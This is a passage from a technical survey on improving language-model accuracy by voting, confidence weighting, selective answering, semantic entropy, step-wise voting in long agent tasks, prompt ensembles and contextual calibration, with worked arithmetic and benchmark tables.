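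Most of the gain came from discarding solutions rather than weighting them. On 30 problems from the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 69.6% with an ordinary vote over 512 samples and 69.9% with votes weighted by average confidence. Counting only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings raised the score to 83.9%, or about four more problems. But the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute this drop to overconfidence in wrong solutions.

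DeepConf can also stop a solution partway through. It first generates 16 complete solutions to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any later solution that drops below it. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight. The stricter version used 44–85% fewer tokens than a 512-sample vote, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 percentage points. Even so, it used many tokens because the baseline was so large. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, another mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model used about 12 million tokens per problem with the ordinary vote and 2.6 million with DeepConf.

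Token confidence is a poor substitute for the vote count. Komiyama and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write five answers to each 2025 AIME problem. Majority voting scored 85.4%, while choosing the answer with the highest token confidence scored 75.8%, about the same as choosing at random (76.3%).

Several methods use more information than the vote count. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights each vote by how much confidence rises or falls between the start and end of the reasoning. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives confident votes more weight when deciding whether to stop sampling early. On GSM8K, this used 23–41% less computation than counting votes alone, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities the model gives to all the possible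 answers at the end of a solution, not just the answer it picks. This may add little for some models, since Bahuguna found that reasoning had usually settled the answer by then.

Iwase and colleagues showed that confidence scores can fail on the difficult problems where voting most needs improvement. On olympiad-level science problems, DeepConf's score for the end of a solution ranked GPT-OSS-120B's correct solutions above its wrong ones only 57% of the time, and P(True) did no better. For Ministral3-14B, DeepConf's score did so only 35% of the time, so wrong solutions tended to get more weight than correct ones.

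Their alternative, prefix consistency, cuts off each solution three-quarters of the way through and has the model rewrite the ending. An answer that appears both times gets up to eight times the weight of one that appears once. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. If there were only two possible answers, at these rates the right one would win a vote over unlimited samples with just over 25% of them.

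Prefix consistency typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, including those used for the rewritten endings, to reach almost all of ordinary voting's maximum accuracy. It did worse than ordinary voting for Nemotron3-30B on the 2025 AIME, where single answers were already 90% accurate. Adaptive-Consistency did better there, using about a fifth as many tokens as ordinary voting.

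### Declining to answer

In selective answering, a system answers only when a signal such as agreement passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions. A graph of accuracy against coverage shows the trade-off. At the far left, the system answers only the questions with the strongest agreement. As the threshold loosens, coverage grows and accuracy usually falls, until the curve ends at the system's accuracy on all questions. If agreement carried no information about correctness, the curve would be flat.

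*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives points on this curve for a panel of four models from different developers:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | At least three agree: coverage | Accuracy | All four agree: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
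| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer on two benchmarks that depend more on knowledge. When all four models agreed, they were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions. Unanimity is the strictest threshold possible with this panel's votes, so changing the threshold cannot filter out the remaining errors.

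The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures the benefit by

U = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

This is the average score when a right answer gains 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ and declining scores zero. If τ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains. On MATH-500, answering only when the panel is unanimous then scores 0.081, compared with 0.056 for answering everything. If τ is 0.5, answering everything scores higher, at 0.456 compared with 0.421 for answering only when the panel is unanimous.

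A model can also supply the signal by checking its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-checking reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% when the model answered 80% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, the gain was smaller, and self-checking made selective answering worse for two of the other models.

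### Agreement measured over meanings

Comparing free-form answers word for word would make a model look uncertain whenever it varied its phrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this. Their method clusters sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the clusters. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

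H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c. If ten answers name the same city in ten different ways, H is 0. If they split 9–1 between two cities, H is 0.33, and if they split 5–3–2 among three, it is 1.03. A system can decline to answer when H is high.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence, and calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of computation. The Decoder describes a version that needs less computation, which trains a simple model, called a probe, to estimate semantic entropy from the language model's internal activity during a single response.

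Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently, as Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford (2024) news release.

### Errors on which a model agrees with itself

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 further samples had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

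They then tested how well several detectors found each kind of error. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can score below 0.5 because the samples always agree on a self-consistent error but sometimes disagree when the greedy answer is right, so the wrong answer can look more trustworthy than the right one. P(True) did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53–0.75, since it doesn't depend on disagreement.

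Another model may not share the mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, and combined a probe trained on that model's internal activity with a similar probe on the model that wrote the answer. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the combination raised the detection score from 0.79 to 0.87.

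This approach requires labelled examples and access to the internals of both models. It also relies heavily on the second model when that model is much larger. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the best combination gave the second model's probe 85% of the weight when that model was Llama3.1-70B and 100% when it was Qwen2.5-72B. Someone who can run the larger model on every question might do better to ask it for the answer.

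*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model's disagreement with an answer directly, so it needs no labelled examples. Averaged over 15 model pairs, this gave higher accuracy than the answering model's own entropy at the same coverage, on both GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method still misses mistakes that both models make.

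## Voting in long tasks and agents

A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Suppose each step has two possible answers, and the model answers it three times and follows the majority. A step then goes wrong only when at least two answers are wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000, so all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. On a single question, the same vote would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

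This calculation requires a task that divides into steps the model can answer separately, and a program that can tell when two answers to a step are the same. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the steps. Suppose instead that a model always gets 99 of the 100 steps right and gets the remaining one right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy per step rises to 99.4%, but it completes the task only 40% of the time. By the jury theorem, voting lowers this further.

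The arithmetic is also too pessimistic for tasks in which the model can notice an earlier mistake and go back to fix it.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, and six disks take 63 moves.

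The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. No prompt included the earlier history, so a long record of moves could not interfere with the model's answers.

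At each step, the system kept drawing answers until one had k more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, take a step with two possible answers where each vote is right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

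1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance that all s steps succeed is this probability raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, a 95% chance of a perfect run would require the following leads:

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At 90% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead about three votes larger. The total compute therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

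The same analysis explains why each call handled a single move. A long answer is rarely entirely correct, so collecting matching correct answers takes many more attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per step, giving each call 100 steps would roughly double the total cost, and giving each call 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 17,000.

The system also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and drew another. About 0.1% of answers shorter than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 10% of longer ones. In one long answer, the model misjudged which disks it could move and then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Such answers were too rare to affect average accuracy much. But errors clustered on certain steps, and discarding suspect answers reduced the number of steps on which the first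 two votes were both wrong.

With k set to 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed three votes. Step 10,241 needed the most, 18, because many answers mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples afterwards.

### From the puzzle to ordinary tasks

The prompt gave GPT-4.1-mini a strategy that required almost no planning. If the previous move had not involved the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with a different disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same. They wanted to test whether a model can follow clear instructions for a very long time, not whether it can work out what to do.

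The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run, which is seldom possible in ordinary projects. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the models themselves determined how to split each problem. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

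In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed that step voting can fail even when the prompt supplies the strategy. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a single row have to swap sides. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers per side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

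| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting at each step | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The last column gives the success rate of their remedy. The system first draws several independent answers to a step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system rejects sequences that contradict moves already made, then votes on the next move. The model may get a step right as part of a longer sequence even if it gets that step wrong in isolation. With 13 checkers per side, this took about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary step voting. The system can still accept a wrong answer if the initial answers all agree on it.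 To make this less likely for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers per side, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70.

The failures on Checkers Jumping may be easier to prevent than they appear from the table. On the hardest steps, o4-mini mostly miscounted a long row of identical checkers and left one out. A program that counted the checkers would reject these answers, just as Meyerson and colleagues' program rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 disks. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a filter. But many other tasks have no rule that a program could check so easily, and in those tasks, a step whose most common answer is wrong would remain a problem.

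Using a website is closer to ordinary work, and the steps are harder to compare. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several next actions at each step, such as clicking a button or typing in a box, and choose the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks, ten proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% and used nearly ten times as many tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty.

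The researchers think the votes were probably split among different descriptions of the same action. They used a language model to merge equivalent actions before counting, so this explanation holds only if the model missed many of them. The Online-Mind2Web figures also come from one run per setting.

Lee and colleagues got better results by voting only when the proposals largely agreed. Otherwise, they called the same model again to read the page and choose among the proposals. With five proposals per step, this raised success from 42.4% to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and from 20.2% to 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These are the best results from several agreement thresholds, and the average across thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. Having the model choose at every step worked less well. In one case it overruled a nine-to-one majority and failed a task that the majority's action would have completed.

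### Voting over whole runs

When a task doesn't divide neatly into steps, a user can run the agent on the whole task several times and vote on the final answers. This protects against compounding errors much less than voting at every step does. In the opening example, each run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. If the final answer is yes or no and any error makes it wrong, a vote over three runs is right only 30% of the time. This rises to 45% if wrong runs never agree with each other and ties are broken at random. Voting at every step takes about as much computation and succeeds 97% of the time, because it corrects errors before later steps build on them.

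Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured the gain from voting over whole runs. Agents based on four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions, ten times each. They could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The table compares one run, a vote over three runs, and answering only when all three agree.

| Model | One run | Vote over three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
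|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Even with all ten runs, Llama gained only 4.4 points and Gemini lost half a point. Requiring unanimity raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini.

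The larger gains come from answering fewer questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the gains from voting. Out of 100 questions, a three-run vote with Claude would give about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Requiring all three runs to agree would give about 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which avoids ten errors but loses 28 right answers.

Some of the disagreements may also be differences in wording. Mehta's agreement score counts only identical answers, and the models often phrased a right answer differently from the answer key. Claude's accuracy was 81.5% when either its answer or the key's only had to contain the other, but 43.6% when the two had to match exactly.

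Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born, and two films have the same title. If the agent opens the page for the wrong film, every later step can be correct and still lead to the wrong birthplace. Other runs start from the same question and use the same search tool, so they are likely to open the same page. Voting can't correct the mistake if the model usually opens the wrong page. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama, which varied more and gained more from voting.

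The study doesn't establish that using tools makes voting less effective. Mehta contrasts these results with the gains of 5 to 17 points in the original self-consistency experiments, but those experiments used older models and different questions. The small gains may have more to do with the benchmark, since Loo found a gain of only 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA without an agent.

Gemini's final answers agreed almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right, but the variation in its actions was a better indicator of accuracy. It was right 86.5% of the time on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41.2% of the time where they followed four or more. Part of this gap arises because harder questions produce more varied runs, but Mehta still found a clear association between variation and accuracy for Gemini after adjusting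 for how well all four models did on each question.

### Choosing among runs that produce code

When an agent runs the same task several times, the runs often include a successful one that a vote fails to pick out. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four increased the chance that at least one was right by about half. Majority voting captured only part of this improvement, as did having the model judge each run or compare runs in pairs. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked less well than letting the models judge their own runs.

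Code is especially hard to vote on because two correct programs may share almost no lines. Short programs are usually compared by running them all on the same inputs. *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups programs that behave identically on every input and returns the shortest program from the largest group, giving preference to groups that ran without errors.

*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) treats this requirement as too strict, because valid programs can differ on an unusual input. Suppose three correct programs agree on nine of ten inputs but each handles the tenth, an empty list, differently. Two faulty programs share a bug and agree with each other on all ten inputs, but with each correct program on only four. If programs are grouped only when they behave identically, the faulty pair forms the largest group. The paper instead chooses the program that agrees most with all the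 others. Each correct program has 26 matching outputs (9 + 9 + 4 + 4) and each faulty one has 22 (10 + 4 + 4 + 4), so this method selects a correct program.

Changes to a large existing program are harder to compare, because the program may need a particular setup to run. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent made four separate attempts at each issue. On average across six settings, picking one of the four patches at random resolved 44.9% of issues, while picking the patch whose changed lines overlapped most with the others resolved 48.0%.

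The researchers also tried comparing patches by their routing inside the models, which were mixture-of-experts models. In these, a router sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. Picking the patch whose routing was most like that of the others resolved 48.2% of issues. This is almost no improvement on comparing the text, which requires no access to the model's internals. Routing did help break ties in text overlap, which occurred on 16–47% of tasks depending on the setting.

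Chen and colleagues also found that agreement between separate attempts was more informative than agreement between actions proposed at the same point in one attempt. Those actions all follow from the same files and test results, so an earlier misreading affects them all. In separate attempts, the agent may have read different files and run different tests before arriving at similar patches. Separate attempts can still share a mistake, however. *EGSS* (2026) describes "consensus errors", in which several runs converge on a plausible but wrong fix and majority voting then selects it.

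Another option is to train a model to judge the patches. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) generated 32 attempts per task and used such models to pick one, but identified selection as a critical bottleneck. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a model that predicts what the tests would report and whether the patch would pass. The model judges each attempt several times, and the attempt with the highest average score is submitted. Averaging doesn't help if the model consistently misses a fault.

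## Prompt ensembles: combining answers to several wordings of one question

A prompt ensemble asks a model the same question in several wordings and combines the answers, much as test-time augmentation combines predictions for altered copies of a photograph. Repeating a single prompt can't remove an error caused by its wording, because every vote shares that wording.

### What changes, and how the answers combine

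A developer can reword the instruction, change the worked examples or their order, or change the template, which is the fixed text and punctuation around the question. For a film review, one template might put "input:" before the review and "sentiment:" before the answer, and another might add only "It was" at the end. Xiao and Zhu also suggest translating the prompt into other languages. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions helps even out a model's preference for a particular position, though calibration corrections address this more directly.

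If the model's answer probabilities are available, the simplest combination is their average. The ensemble returns the answer y that maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ p(y | x, fᵢ)

where x is the question, fᵢ is template i and N is the number of templates. A majority vote needs only the answers themselves.

Voting and averaging can disagree, as they can with deep ensembles. Suppose three templates give a review a 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05 probability of being positive. A vote returns "positive" by two to one, but the average is 0.40, so averaging returns "negative". Averaging does better if the third template helped the model notice sarcasm, but worse if that template makes the model call nearly every review negative, because one extreme probability can outweigh two sound ones. A weighted vote tries to handle such cases by giving more weight to templates with higher estimated accuracy.

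### Template ensembles

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested 21 models on four text-classification datasets and found that a poor template could lower even the strongest models' accuracy to the level of random guessing. Templates that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. The researchers therefore averaged the answer probabilities over five randomly chosen templates. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews, with two worked examples in each prompt. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across random seeds, in percentage points.

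| Model | One template | Five templates averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% (17) | 74% (7) |
| Falcon 7B | 77% (16) | 81% (0) |
| Falcon 40B | 79% (17) | 93% (1) |
| Llama 2 13B | 79% (17) | 85% (9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% (14) | 95% (1) |

Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates. With fewer, one bad template could lower accuracy. Voronov and colleagues also tried voting, but it did poorly on tasks with many categories, perhaps because five votes among 14 categories often tie.

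The table compares five calls with one, but calling a single template five times would not have closed the gap. This method reads the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling, so repeating a prompt gives almost exactly the same numbers, and extra calls help only if the prompt changes.

### Ask Me Anything

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) improved the prompts before combining their answers. In one example, the model reads that John asked Mark to join a family trip to the cinema to see Jurassic Park, and must decide whether the statement "John went to the park" is valid. Their method first has the model turn the statement into a question, such as "Where did John go?", instead of asking it for "true" or "false". In a second call, the model answers that question from the context. They vary the worked examples and question styles to produce three to six of these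 two-step chains, each with one vote.

Arora and colleagues then weighted the votes without using any labelled answers. The principle is easiest to see with three prompts and two possible answers. Suppose the prompts' errors are independent and don't depend on which answer is right. Let aᵢ be twice prompt i's accuracy minus 1, and let cᵢⱼ be twice the rate at which prompts i and j agree, minus 1. Then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and so

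a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If prompts 1 and 2 agree 66% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58%, and 2 and 3 agree 54%, the three values of c are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. This gives a₁ = 0.8, or 90% accuracy for the first prompt, and 70% and 60% for the others. The best weight for an independent vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The weights here are 2.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the first prompt's answer wins even when the other two both disagree with it.

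This calculation also assumes that the prompts are right more often than wrong, since accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. Shared errors raise agreement too, which makes prompts look more accurate than they are. When Arora and colleagues varied only the worked examples, two prompts were both wrong on about 42% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. For independent prompts with 60% accuracy, the figure would be 25%. Their method therefore also estimates which prompts depend on each other. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on the nine tasks where it found such dependencies.

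With this method, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J matched or beat the published results of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. On CB, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage, reformatting alone raised GPT-J's accuracy from 25.0% to 83.3%, and weighted voting added only 0.6 points. On RTE, a similar test, reformatting raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.7%, and weighted voting raised it to 75.1%.

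Weighted voting beat a simple majority by up to 8.7 points and lost on four of the 20 tasks, by at most one point. A simple majority could also do worse than the average individual prompt. With ten ready-made prompts for another model, T0, it scored 60.6% on RTE, compared with an average of 64.6% for the individual prompts and 69.7% for the weighted vote.

### Retests on newer models

Template ensembles did less well in *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with other remedies on 52 tasks and eight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging probabilities significantly reduced the gap between the best and worst formats on only four of the eight models, and average accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. The researchers traced the loss to cases where a single badly performing format distorted the average.

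They then tried majority voting on two much larger models, using ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy, one format | Accuracy, vote | Best-to-worst gap, one format | Gap, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Voting narrowed the gap in 19 of 20 cases and left accuracy almost unchanged. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the better result to voting's resistance to outliers. That is plausible, but they didn't test averaging on these two models. The larger models also started with smaller gaps than Llama 3.1 8B, which had a gap of 16 points on the same tasks. On individual tasks, though, the larger models still had gaps of 8 to 10 points.

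### Repeating one prompt or varying it

Before making a fixed number of calls, a user can check how much repetition could help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two calls per question, on questions with known answers, are enough to bound the gain from voting. To derive a simple version of such a bound, suppose a call answers a given question correctly with probability p. Exactly one of two calls is then right with probability 2p(1 − p). A vote that needs more than half the calls to be right can gain at most 1 − p when p is above one half, which is no more than 2p(1 − p), and gains nothing when p is below one half. So if one call in a pair is right and the other wrong on 4% of questions, such a vote can add at most 4 percentage points to accuracy, however many calls it uses.

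Repeated calls can be too alike for voting to help much, as in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which scored conversations against set criteria. Its repeated calls had an agreement score of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Varying the prompt can change which answer wins a large vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 30% of the time with one wording, 70% with a second and 80% with a third. A large vote using only the first wording gives the wrong answer. Splitting the calls equally among the three wordings gives an average of 60%, so a large vote gives the right answer. But if the rates are 90%, 40% and 10%, the average is 47%, and a large vote across all three gives the wrong answer even though the first wording alone would have given the right one.

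Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, tested this trade-off with the number of answers held at 40. They either sampled all 40 from the original wording of a mathematics problem or divided them among paraphrases that the same model had written. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Benchmark | Original wording | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
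| AQuA | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

A single paraphrase written by the model scored about four points lower on average than the original wording. Spreading the answers over eight paraphrases raised the score by about six points, to about two points above the original. These gains are small for benchmarks of at most 300 questions, and writing the paraphrases takes some extra computation. But eight paraphrases also beat the original wording on all four benchmarks with Llama 2 70B.

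Zhou and colleagues stress the improvement on hard problems, defined as those where at most half the answers to the original wording were right. On GSM8K, accuracy on these rose from 24.5% to 39.4%. This definition exaggerates the benefit because it selects problems on which the original wording did badly, so almost any other wording would look better on them. Their figures imply that accuracy on the remaining problems fell from nearly 100% to about 97.5%.

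Varied prompts also did better in a more recent comparison, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), in which models judged whether olympiad-level proofs were correct. The ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as one for checking that each theorem's conditions hold. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. With Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, this was more accurate, and more consistent from run to run, than making all 12 calls with the best single prompt. The repeated prompt did worse even though the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

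The gain in consistency has a mathematical explanation. If call i accepts a proof with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average over N calls, the variance of the number of acceptances is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

For the same average acceptance rate, the count therefore varies less when the prompts' individual rates differ more. If each of the 12 calls has a two-thirds chance of accepting a proof, the ensemble accepts it in 63% of runs. If eight prompts always accept it and four always reject it, the average is the same but the ensemble accepts it every time, though that verdict may still be wrong.

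Some of the gain in accuracy may come from better prompts rather than variety. A coding agent refined the ensemble over 30 rounds on 200 labelled proofs, and Naik and colleagues chose the final version using another 400. But variety seems to matter for finding errors. In an earlier search, the strictest of 12 prompts correctly identified 108 of 140 errors, and the 12 together identified 137. Those prompts were too strict to use alone. They rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so the final ensemble needed a different set of prompts and a voting threshold.

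In *RE-PRESENT* (2026), the difference was much smaller. The system already combined several models and made extra calls only when they disagreed. For an ensemble of models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, repeating the question unchanged added 0.26 to 0.42 percentage points, while presenting the candidate answers in two new ways added about 0.76.

In these tests, varying the prompt works better than repeating it, usually by a small margin, as long as the variants are about as good as the original. A few labelled questions are enough to rule out very poor templates. If one prompt is clearly better than the rest, repeating it may work better.

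### New wordings and new approaches

Rewording a problem may not change how a model solves it. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) grouped models' internal activity into clusters that correspond to solution approaches. Asking for a different approach moved the activity to another cluster 60–96% of the time. For seven of the eight models, a paraphrase left the activity in the same cluster 70–84% of the time.

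Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether voting is more accurate when the solutions take different approaches. They gave three models plans for solving each problem, such as using algebra or geometry, then took votes over equal numbers of solutions that covered more or fewer plans. Voting was more accurate when the solutions covered more plans, even though the average quality of a single solution was the same in every group. The test favoured varied approaches, because it included only problems where at least three plans had led a small model to the right answer. In a separate experiment, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry them out.

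Paraphrases may also be more useful for finding errors than for collecting votes. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) uses them to identify critical tokens in a solution, then corrects the reasoning at those points. This method was significantly more accurate than a majority vote over four variants of each question with ten answers per variant.

### What remains after combining prompts

A prompt ensemble leaves the model unchanged, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes under every wording. But disagreement between prompts can flag some doubtful answers. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), a study of how to choose worked examples, reports results for a five-member ensemble on 1,000 items. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 on the 225 items where all members agreed and 0.68 on the 427 items where they gave three different labels. A system that required unanimity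 would decline 775 of the 1,000 items.

The whole ensemble must also run for every query. Ask Me Anything needs at least two calls per chain, or six to twelve per question, and the proof checker needs twelve.

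## Calibration corrections: removing a model's built-in preference for certain answers

A prompt ensemble weakens a model's preference for certain answers by averaging over prompts that favour different ones. A calibration correction measures the preference and divides it out of the answer probabilities. Most corrections need some preparatory model calls, then only one call per question.

In this section, calibration means correcting a model's built-in preference for certain answers, much as engineers correct a measuring instrument. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) compare a skewed model to a weighing scale that needs zeroing. In the usual statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model with no built-in preference can still be overconfident. For example, it could be right only 80% of the time when its confidence is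 99%.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. In one case, swapping the order of two example film reviews lowered the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 88.5% to 51.3%. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in ordinary text. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When it sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

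These preferences usually produced a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 50%, but with a threshold of 68% it would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the review with a content-free input such as "N/A".
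2. Record the probability of each label. Suppose "positive" gets 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. An input with no content should give 0.5 each, so the method treats the difference as skew.
3. Run a real review through the same prompt. Suppose it gets 0.6 and 0.4.
4. Divide each probability by the one from step 2. This gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33.
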